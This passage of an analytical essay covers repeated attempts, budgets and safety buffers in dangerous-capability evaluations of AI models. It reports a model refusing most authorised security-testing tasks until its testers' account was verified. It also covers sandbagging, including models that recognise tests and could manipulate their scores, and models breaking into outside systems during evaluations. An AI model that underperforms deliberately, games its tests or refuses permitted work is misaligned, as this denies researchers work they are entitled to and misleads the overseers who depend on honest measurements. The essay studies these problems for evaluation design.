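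Ten attempts also had two advantages that the table doesn't show. The software ended an attempt once the model had given much the same answer three times in a row, and most unsuccessful attempts ended this way before their tokens ran out. Ten attempts could therefore use more tokens in total than one, even though the limits were equal. On HealthBench, the grading model was also inconsistent. Its grades were too high about as often as too low, so the errors would cancel in an average. But with ten attempts, one mistakenly high grade is enough for success, so part of the 28-point gain is probably noise.

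Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts. The evidence is thin, since it covers only six models and 12 FrontierMath problems, but the trend fits AISI's finding that newer models make better use of long attempts.

Studies of other kinds of work help explain when to restart. *SEAR* (2026), which tested AI agents that write programs to control robots, found that the choice depends on how long a model usually takes to reach its first success. If a short attempt ends before then, one long session works better. For some slower models, splitting a two-hour budget into 40-minute attempts lowered scores by 5 to 24 percentage points. One of them, Kimi K3, submitted a program in 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions.

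Continuing for too long wastes money as well. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score on one task from 52.0 to 52.7. For the same total cost, taking the best of several 6-hour sessions would have raised it by about 3.4 points. In a different kind of search, *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) found that runs of 10 to 20 rounds did better for the money than runs of one round or 30.

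### Where cost per success is lowest

AISI suggests calculating the expected cost per success at many budgets. The table shows a hypothetical task on which the model rarely succeeds early and often succeeds between $1 and $10. If it is still working after $10, it has usually made a mistake it can't recover from.

| Limit per attempt | Attempts that succeed within it | Average cost of an attempt | Expected cost per success |
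|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.2% | $1.00 | $500 |
| $5 | 5% | $4.90 | $98 |
| $10 | 12% | $9.47 | $79 |
| $20 | 16% | $18.07 | $113 |
| $50 | 20% | $42.67 | $213 |

The cost is lowest when each attempt is limited to about $10. With a $1 limit, almost every attempt ends too soon, and with a $50 limit, most of the money goes on attempts that have effectively already failed. AISI and Irregular both found that cost fell and then rose in this way as the limit increased on their difficult tasks.

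In general, an attempt is worth continuing as long as the next dollar spent on it is more likely to produce a success than the average dollar. In the table, a $10 limit yields one success per $79, or about a 1.3% chance of success per dollar. An attempt that reaches $10 without success has about a 0.45% chance per dollar over the next $10, so starting a new attempt is cheaper.

A sensible attacker would find roughly the same limit by trial and error, so the lowest point is the best estimate of what a success would cost. An evaluator who tested only with a $50 limit would report $213, nearly three times that estimate.

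The lowest point is a poor choice of limit for the test itself. The average cost over many tasks may be lowest at a limit that cuts off every success on the hardest ones, such as those that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens. It is better to test with a large limit and work out the results for smaller limits from the same transcripts, which requires no extra runs. This works only if the model isn't given its limit, since a model may behave differently when told it has little time left. With few successes, the estimated cost at the lowest point will also tend to be slightly too low, because the evaluator picks that point after seeing the results, but in a safety test it is better to underestimate this cost than to overestimate it.

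### Spending on attack and on defence

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used this method to compare attack with defence. For attack, models made three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges. For defence, they searched a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated break-ins. Each attempt had a limit of $2.10, which the models were not told. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80.

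| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attack more reliably than defence. On attack tasks it paid for more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start, while on defence tasks it often paid for further searches after the model had missed the important evidence. In a separate test with a $4.20 limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash's defence score rose by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error.

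The pattern holds for two of the three models in the table. The third, GPT-5.5, gained more on defence, partly because it had little room left to improve on attack. The defence questions have also been public for years. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned about half the points without seeing the logs, probably because the material was in their training data, and a larger budget can't improve on answers a model can already give. Since each side has only one set of tasks, the difference may come from these particular tasks. A limit that is adequate for one kind of task can be too low for another.

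The study also shows that cost per success means little without the success rate, because refusals cost almost nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attack attempts and succeeded on the other 11. The whole run cost $1.55, or $0.14 per success, the lowest of any model. GPT-5.5 succeeded about 110 times at $0.39 each. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although other things may have changed between the two runs.

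The definition of cost per solved challenge also needs checking before figures are compared. The published figure for GPT-5.5 is $1.16, three times the $0.39 above, because Kassianik and colleagues appear to have divided the cost of all three attempts by the average number of challenges solved in one. Comparing the published figure with Irregular's would overstate the cost threefold.

### What a report should state

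Someone who wants to interpret a score from many attempts needs to know:

- how many attempts the model made at each task, and how many succeeded
- how the evaluator turned those attempts into a score, for example by averaging them or by counting a task as solved after one success
- what limit each attempt had, in tokens, turns, time or money
- how much the evaluator spent on each task that the model never solved
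- which k the evaluator chose for pass@k, and that the choice came before the test

Readers can calculate pass@k themselves from the successes on each task. Fixing k beforehand prevents a developer from choosing a value that gives a convenient answer. For instance, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every task would fall below a 50% threshold on pass@5 but exceed it on pass@10.

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for security work, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model. The team fixed its budget and settings before testing, so the practice is feasible, but it is uncommon. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on their five benchmarks, including developers' reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 56% gave no number of attempts per task, and 93% gave no cost limit. Those benchmarks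 mostly measure general ability, and safety reports may state these limits more often.

Three safety reports from 2026 differ widely in what they disclose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* came out in May, as did Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reported on Anthropic's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* followed in September. The table covers AISI's simulated company networks, the ExploitBench tests in Anthropic's report, and all of Irregular's tests.

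| | AISI | Cheng and colleagues | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 10 | 3 in each of two versions | not stated |
| Successes per task | stated | best result only | not stated |
| Limit per attempt | up to 100 million tokens | 300 turns | not stated |
| Spending in dollars | not stated | overall figure | not stated |
| k fixed beforehand | not stated | not stated | not stated |

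AISI gives the most useful results. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. AISI says it limits attempts to 2.5 million tokens in a separate set of shorter tasks to keep models comparable over time, and because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for the test to measure them. It acknowledges that results under this limit understate what they can do. AISI's earlier report on the easier network, from April, also gives the number of attempts each model made at each budget, which matters because some models had fewer attempts at the largest budget.

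AISI leaves out prices. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites AISI's earlier paper on these networks, where the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 for 100 million tokens. He says Mythos costs five times as much per token. If each of its ten attempts cost about $400, each of the six successes on the easier network cost roughly $670, including the cost of the failed attempts. This rough estimate is more useful for judging who could afford such an attack than the success rate of 6 in 10.

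Cheng and colleagues state their limits clearly, but readers could easily miss how they combine attempts. They ran two versions of the test, one of which prompted the model to keep working or to finish in time, and counted a flaw if any of six attempts across both versions succeeded. By that count, Mythos Preview took full control of the target program for 21 of 41 flaws. On a third test, where models stole simulated money from faulty financial programs, they reported the best of eight attempts.

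Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on its hardest set of tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once". Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how demanding "at least once" is. Irregular also wrote that Astra's successful attempts were much cheaper than Sol's at equal token prices, but it didn't report the cost per success, a measure it had proposed itself. The cost of a successful attempt can be a small fraction of the cost per success. In Irregular's own network challenge, the two figures were $7.15 and $965.

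A normal testing programme can include repeated attempts. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 that allowed ten attempts per task, each limited to 100 messages. They reported Cybench scores of 35% for pass@1 and 45% for pass@10. They also warned that the results might understate what o1 could do, because they had spent far less than a human expert would cost.

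### Keeping the tests contained

More attempts by capable models also create more chances for something to go wrong outside the test. Soon after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that test machines had been left connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had supplied the test environments.

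Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a break-in, about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. The real runs were not independent, since four of the six came from the same scenario. One faulty environment can allow repeated break-ins, and proper isolation may prevent them entirely, so fixing the environment reduces the risk far more than cutting the number of attempts.

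Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. That means checking every route to the internet before a test begins, watching the models while they work, and reading transcripts afterwards. Each additional attempt adds more monitoring and reading. A failure can also delay testing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble.

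The published prices leave most of this out. Kassianik and colleagues, for example, count only the models and paid search tools, not computing infrastructure or staff time. Attackers don't need to contain the model, so an attempt usually costs them less than it costs the evaluator. An evaluator who can't afford 300 contained attempts at every task should concentrate attempts on the unsolved tasks that matter most in the threat model.

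## Repeated attempts as a safety buffer

Some developers allow ten attempts even where an attacker would get only one, because counting a task as solved after one success in ten gives them an earlier warning of dangerous capabilities. How much earlier depends on how fast models improve and on whether failed attempts were due to bad luck or to a problem that more attempts can't fix.

### What a buffer has to cover

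Evaluators often elicit less capability from a model than someone else could. METR's 2024 protocol proposed, as a practical standard, that elicitation is good enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" raise the score. An evaluator who falls short of that standard needs a safety margin to cover the difference.

Techniques also improve after a model is released or stolen. Anthropic (2023) allowed for this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. The policy counted a model as dangerous if extra post-training could make it so for less than 1% of the original training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is less than $1 million of further work.

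Finally, the developer's own models improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold growth in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that would have produced the same ability without better training methods. It also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could continue during the tests. But if a model just misses the trigger and the next test comes after fourfold growth, only a factor of 1.5 remains to cover slow testing, weak elicitation and techniques not yet found.

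An alarm set exactly at the dangerous level will come too late, as a simple model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, shows. They place all dangers on a single scale and suppose that evaluators report the highest level at which any test caught the AI system. This is a lower bound, since the tests can miss abilities but can't detect ones that don't exist. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, then once the system is a distance d past a threshold,

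chance that the tests have detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−rd)

When a system crosses the trigger, d is zero and so is the chance of detection. Detection becomes 95% likely only when d is about 3/r, so the trigger has to be that far below the level of real concern. Extra attempts increase r by making a test less likely to miss an ability the system has, but they don't help at levels of danger for which nobody has written a test.

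### How much warning ten attempts give

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at half of the relevant tasks on a single attempt. A company that waits for 50% on pass@1 gets no warning. If it acts at 50% on pass@10 instead, and the tasks are equally hard, it acts when the chance of success per attempt reaches 6.7%, because a model with that chance fails ten times in a row half the time.

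Converting this gap into months requires an assumption about the rate of progress, which is easiest to express in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The odds are about 0.07 when the chance is 6.7%, and 1 when it is 50%, so they have to grow about fourteenfold, or double 3.8 times. If they double every two months, a rate chosen only for illustration, the company gets 7.6 months of warning. If they double every month, it gets 3.8 months.

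| Attempts allowed (k) | Chance per attempt when pass@k is 50% | Growth in odds needed to reach 50% on pass@1 | Warning, if odds double every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 2.4 times | 2.5 months |
| 5 | 13% | 6.7 times | 5.5 months |
| 10 | 6.7% | 14 times | 7.6 months |
| 100 | 0.7% | 144 times | 14.3 months |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1,440 times | 21 months |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds less than seven months of warning and costs ten times as much. Testing more often is usually a cheaper way to get the same protection. The company learns that a model has crossed the trigger only when it next runs the tests, so testing every six months could reduce the 7.6 months of warning to 1.6, while testing every three months would leave at least 4.6.

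Differences in difficulty between tasks matter less than one might expect. Suppose the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and the rest are equally hard. Pass@10 then reaches 50% when the average chance of success per attempt is already 24%. Although that margin looks much thinner, the odds of success on the harder tasks still have to grow more than twelvefold before pass@1 reaches 50%, which gives 7.3 months of warning.

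Sudden jumps in ability are a bigger problem. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at every task. Its pass@10 is 40%, which is too low to raise an alarm. If the next model has thirty times the odds of success, it succeeds in 61% of its attempts. The company's models have then gone from below the trigger to beyond the dangerous level without any warning. A new training method or tool that multiplies the odds by more than fourteen can have the same effect.

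### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

Anthropic's 2023 policy applied this kind of buffer to autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. It listed five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. They included adding a feature to a web program and writing software that spreads to unprotected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Each try could cost up to about $1,000, so the whole test could cost about $50,000.

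Anthropic said it chose the 50% mark, which it called conservative, to implement the buffer. It gave no measurement linking a one-in-ten success rate on half the tasks to a sixfold margin in effective compute.

With only five tasks, the result also depends heavily on luck. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would pass at least three of the five tasks, and so trigger the alarm, 77% of the time. A model with a 3% chance would trigger it 12% of the time. Anthropic later described the rule in its model card for Claude 3 in a way that obscured this problem, as requiring "at least 10% pass rate (i.e. succeeding at one in ten attempts)", as quoted in *Responsible Scaling* by IAPS, a policy research organisation. But one success in ten doesn't establish a 10% success rate, because a model with a 5% rate will succeed at least once in ten tries 40% of the time. IAPS instead complained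 that the boundary was hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

In 2024, a dispute arose over what the rule meant. If the score defined the dangerous level, a model that reached it needed stronger safeguards before training could continue. But in its May report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called the score a "yellow line", which suggested it was only a warning. Stein-Perlman objected that the company had weakened its policy without formally changing it.

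In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that "yellow line" was the company's internal term for the score at which it could no longer rule out the dangerous level, and that this score should trigger the next set of safeguards. Another commenter pointed out that the policy's main text defined the dangerous level as a 50% success rate on the tasks in an appendix, but the appendix called its tests "warning sign evaluations" and described the five tasks as only examples. The definition could therefore refer to a broad class of tasks, and the yellow line to those five. The commenter concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but that it had either picked a poor warning test or considered the five tasks unusually easy and failed to say so. Stein-Perlman withdrew his objection.

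Anthropic also acknowledged that the policy had been ambiguous. The ambiguity matters because a score can't be both at the dangerous level and safely below it. If occasional success is already dangerous, as it may be for an attacker who can retry freely, then one success in ten tries provides no buffer, and the trigger has to be set lower.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-n and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers. It still believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A staff member was more precise, saying that under-elicitation had been significant but didn't matter because the models were far enough below the thresholds. This is a legitimate use of a buffer, but the estimate of its size came from the same poorly elicited tests, so it needed some independent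 support.

That month's revised policy also extended the interval for post-training improvements from three months to six. According to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The change is defensible for a model far below the threshold, but for a model just under the trigger, six months would use up three of the 3.8 doublings in the example above.

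For AI research, Anthropic later built the buffer into the difficulty of the tasks. It would rule out the dangerous level if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This test depends less on luck than one success in ten attempts does, but it becomes outdated as models improve. By METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time in June 2026, so a checkpoint of two to eight hours would no longer rule out much.

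### Early warnings measured in computing power

Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework defined its buffer by how much a model could improve before the next test. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Passing one of its "early warning evaluations" was meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

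DeepMind researchers tentatively suggested such a trigger for self-proliferation, the ability of a model to spread and sustain itself. They judged that a model that met the trigger was probably within sixfold growth of the dangerous level. But a buffer requires that a model that has *not* met the trigger is almost certainly more than sixfold growth away from that level. Otherwise, a model could stay below the trigger in one test and become dangerous before the next.

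Measuring the buffer in computing power lets evaluators compare it directly with the gains from better tools and prompts. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* uses the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. If two techniques each have a gain of three and their effects multiply, their combined gain is nine, which exceeds a sixfold buffer.

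A score from repeated attempts doesn't convert into these units automatically. To know that a score of 50% on pass@10 is sixfold growth away from danger, a developer would have to run the same tests on models trained with different amounts of computing power and measure how quickly their success rates rose.

### What current policies require

Anthropic no longer publishes a fixed pass mark of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says the company can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, which is the weakness of this approach. It is harder for an outsider to check whether an argument is strong enough than whether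 a model has solved three tasks out of five.

The policy does leave room for buffers. For AI that automates research, Anthropic suggests it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has also committed to keeping at least its existing level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. Once those safeguards are in place, a false alarm at the same threshold adds little burden, and the margin below the next threshold matters more.

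Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. They also agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as people who might realistically misuse it could. The code does not specify how large the margin should be or how many attempts to allow, so a developer could comply with one attempt per task if it justified its margin in another way.

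Google still uses an alert threshold below its critical levels, as its 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro showed. OpenAI warned in its March 2026 report on GPT-5.4 that its results were a lower bound, and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer attempts or different software might bring out more capability. The warning is useful, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much more. A developer that gives a lower bound should also estimate how far the model's capability might exceed it, and explain which part of its scoring rule covers that gap.

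### Whether more attempts cover better tools and training

Repeated attempts are an indirect way to account for better elicitation. They raise scores, as better elicitation would, but not necessarily on the same tasks or by the same amount.

METR (2024) measured some of the gains directly, using AI agents built on versions of GPT-4. The agents worked on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, writing small programs and answering hard science questions. The simplest agent solved 5% of the tasks with the model before any post-training, and 30% with OpenAI's June 2023 version. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

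OpenAI's post-training multiplied the odds of success by about 8, and METR's additions multiplied them by 1.4. The combined factor is a little under 12, which is less than the factor of 14 that a pass@10 rule provides. This is encouraging, especially since evaluators normally test models that have already had post-training, for which the relevant factor is 1.4.

But an average can hide much larger gains on individual tasks. If the raw model had a 5% chance at every task, its pass@10 would have been 40%, slightly above the best agent's 38%. If it had a 25% chance at a fifth of the tasks and no chance at the rest, its pass@10 would have been only 19%, and a company using it to estimate the effect of better elicitation would have predicted only half of the best agent's score. METR did not make ten attempts at each task, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

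METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks that these agents were likely to find neither trivial nor impossible, which may have exaggerated the differences, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Other factors may have made the estimates too low. The tasks were not especially dangerous, so OpenAI may already have trained its model well for them, leaving less room for improvement than on a real attack. METR could also fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. A thief would have access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and METR's *Resources* says that someone with such access could probably do significantly better.

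Later results suggest that the size of the gain depends on what was wrong with the original test. When Wei and colleagues improved a working hacking system in 2025, its success rate rose from 58% to at least 81%. This roughly tripled the odds of success, even with the extra attempts included. A pass@10 buffer would easily cover a gain that large.

Correcting a serious mistake can raise a model's score by far more than this buffer can cover. One such correction raised the score on Meta's cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100%. Even with repeated attempts, a model with a 5% chance on every item would not have triggered the alarm. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most hacking tasks until OpenAI verified the testers' account, and its odds of success then rose 66-fold.

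Repeated attempts provide an adequate buffer for improvements that could still be made to a competent test, but they can't make up for a poor one. Evaluators should fix the obvious faults, such as refusals and missing tools, before relying on extra attempts to cover the rest.

### When more attempts show nothing

Extra attempts are useless if the model has no chance of success on any of them. A model without a web browser can't look up a page it needs, however often it tries. Extra attempts also don't help if the token budget for each one is too small, as 10 million tokens may have been for the hardest of AISI's hacking tasks.

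Statistically, a long run of failures can only put an upper bound on the model's chance of success under the conditions of the test. The failures look the same whether the model lacks the ability or the test prevents it from succeeding, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts to tell the difference. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a person to do this and summarise why the model had failed.

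A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model can always do a task but has an independent 90% chance of hiding this on each attempt, ten attempts have a 65% chance of exposing it. But all ten attempts start with the same model and instructions. If these lead it to hide its ability once, they will probably do so nearly every time, and ten failures would then be little more informative than one.

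Apollo Research tested GPT-5.4 for this behaviour, and OpenAI published the results. The model's accuracy on a set of questions fell by 6 percentage points when it had an incentive to do badly. It did not underperform without an explicit goal that rewarded failure. A 6-point drop is well within the buffer. If the true score were 50%, for example, a fall to 44% would reduce the odds by only about a fifth.

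The good result is less reassuring because Apollo's reading of the transcripts suggests that the model often recognised the situation as a test and decided not to manipulate its score. A model that can recognise a test could also decide to do so. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says that it can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Other checks are better suited to this problem than more attempts. METR advises evaluators to confirm that a model succeeds more often on easier tasks, and almost always on the easiest. To pass this check, a model that was deliberately underperforming would have to fail in a believable pattern across many tasks, without access to its other attempts. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

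### False alarms

The main objection to this kind of buffer is that it exaggerates the danger. A model that just reaches 50% on pass@10 fails about fourteen of every fifteen individual attempts, so it would rarely complete an operation that needs several successes in a row. Pausing training or restricting customers because of such a model has downsides, and repeated false alarms may lead a company to stop taking its own thresholds seriously.

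The usual reply is that a fuller test can identify a false alarm, but a missed danger may become apparent only after someone has caused harm. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model triggered the alarm before the required safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If it found that the buffer was wider than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. METR likewise recommended that developers often respond to an early warning by pausing to build better tests, rather than immediately taking expensive measures against a risk that might not exist.

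With 100 attempts at each of five tasks, an evaluator could measure an average success rate of 7% to within about two percentage points. This would cost up to $500,000 at Anthropic's 2023 limit of $1,000 per attempt. But it would show only how well the model did with the original prompts and tools, so a fuller test also has to include a serious effort to improve them. If the success rate then stays near 7%, the alarm was probably false, but if it rises to 40%, the alarm was justified.

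The reply also depends on the company wanting an honest answer. By the time it runs the fuller test, the company may have a finished model and a launch date. METR warned that developers could face intense pressure to design the new tests to produce the result they want, and called for independent experts to examine both the tests and the results. It is safest to prepare the fuller test, and decide how to interpret it, before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

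A company can also apply the safeguards despite a possible false alarm, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. The model reached the warning score on all three cybersecurity tests, two of which counted a task as solved after a single success among many attempts. OpenAI said it was not certain that the model had High capability but "cannot rule out the possibility", and it treated the model as High. This was reasonable because OpenAI had already built most of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, so a false alarm would do it little harm. Much of the harm would fall on legitimate security researchers, whose requests the safeguards may block.

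OpenAI used less of a buffer when it concluded that GPT-5.4 was *below* a threshold. It ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. One of its three tests used the set of 20 research problems, scored by pass@1, and no model had scored above 8.33%. If the best model had the same chance of solving each problem, its pass@10 would be 58%, enough to trigger an alarm at 50%. But if it always solved the same one or two problems, its pass@10 would be no higher than its pass@1. Ten attempts at each problem, or 200 in all, would show which case is closer to the truth.

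## Repeated attempts as a forecast of later models

Stein-Perlman's remaining reason for allowing many attempts is that a model that solves a task once in ten attempts today may solve it nearly every time after more post-training. This is plausible given how developers train models, but experimental results are mixed on how far it goes. On ordinary mathematics tests, training usually achieves much less than one would expect from a high pass@k. On one set of artificial tasks, however, a model that had failed all 9,600 test attempts succeeded about half the time after training.

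### How training makes rare successes more common

Much post-training now uses tasks with an automatic checker, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with tests. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the training program repeats four steps:

1. It has the model make a group of attempts at a task, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
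3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It changes the model slightly, so that attempts with a positive result become likelier and those with a negative result become less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation favours rare successes. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its adjusted reward is about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If half the attempts succeed, the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1. But if every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the rewards in the group are equal and the task has no effect on the model.

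The model therefore has to succeed at a task at least once before it can learn directly from that task. The table shows how often this happens for different values of p, the chance of success on one attempt, assuming p stays the same across attempts.

| p | At least one success in a group of 16 | At least one success in ten such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 80% |
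| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is pass@16. Before training starts, evaluators can measure pass@16 on the training tasks and subtract the share of tasks on which all 16 attempts succeed. The result is the expected share of tasks that the model can learn from in the first group of attempts. This is the most direct connection between repeated attempts in a test and the results of later training.

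The table leaves out what the model learns from other tasks. Practice on easy problems may teach a method that also works on harder ones, so p can rise on a task the model has never solved. p can also fall if training on easy tasks discourages an approach that only the hard ones need.

### Evidence that training mainly makes models more consistent

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems,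 the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
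| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 more than quadrupled on the training problems and nearly tripled on the new ones, while pass@256 fell slightly on both. Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. Of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one original model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed, but it failed on four that the original had solved.

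Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' high scores. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound.

If post-training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, a test of the finished model may miss abilities that the base model (the model before post-training) occasionally shows. A developer that plans to release both should test both with many attempts.

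Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked at which problems improve. They made 256 attempts at each problem, before and after training, with two small Qwen models. For the smaller model, the average gains on the training problems depended heavily on how often it had succeeded before:

| Successes in 256 attempts before training | Success rate before training | Average gain |
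|---|---|---|
| 0 | none observed | 0.5 points |
| 1 to 4 | 0.4% to 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| 17 to 64 | 7% to 25% | 24.7 points |
| 65 to 128 | 25% to 50% | 36.6 points |

Before training, the smaller model solved 18 of 500 new problems between one and four times each. After training, 11 of those 18 were still in that range, three were never solved, and only four were solved five or more times.

This is a fairly direct test of Anthropic's reason for its one-in-ten rule, that developers could easily turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one. On these figures, training would raise a 10% rate to about 35% on average, a large improvement, though the model would still fail most of the time. A 1% rate would hardly change. However, the models were small, and a large developer would train for longer and on more varied tasks.

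Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the method uses groups of attempts. With eight attempts per group, hard problems usually produce only failures, so the easier problems determine how the model changes. Larger groups should include rare successes more often. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, the trained model's score at 128 attempts improved slightly, but the original model still scored higher when given enough attempts.

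Reinforcement learning also did more than make the model produce its existing solutions more often. When Kim and colleagues trained the original model on its own correct answers, its score on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct answers from the reinforcement-trained version raised the score to 74.2%. That version's answers were evidently better to learn from, even though its pass@256 had not improved.

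### Choosing k for a forecast

When k is very large, a model's pass@k is a poor forecast of its pass@1 after training. Yue and colleagues tried six versions of reinforcement learning, and in every case the trained model's pass@1 on new competition problems was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. The gap was smaller on easier tests but still large.

The table compares scores before and after training in four cases and gives an estimate of the k that would have produced the right forecast. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and Omni-MATH is the source of the competition problems.

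| Model and test | pass@1 before | pass@256 before | pass@1 after | k that would have forecast it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 74.4% | about 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2% | 69.1% | 25.1% | about 4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, MATH-500 | 60.6% | 97.2% | 74.2% | about 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 54.9% | 95.8% | 63.6% | about 2 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two scores before training, assuming that success rates vary between problems according to a beta distribution. Under this assumption, pass@10 would have been too high as a forecast by 2 to 20 points. Ten attempts would therefore have been a reasonable, slightly pessimistic choice in these cases, while 256 attempts would have suggested that a model could nearly master MATH-500 after training.

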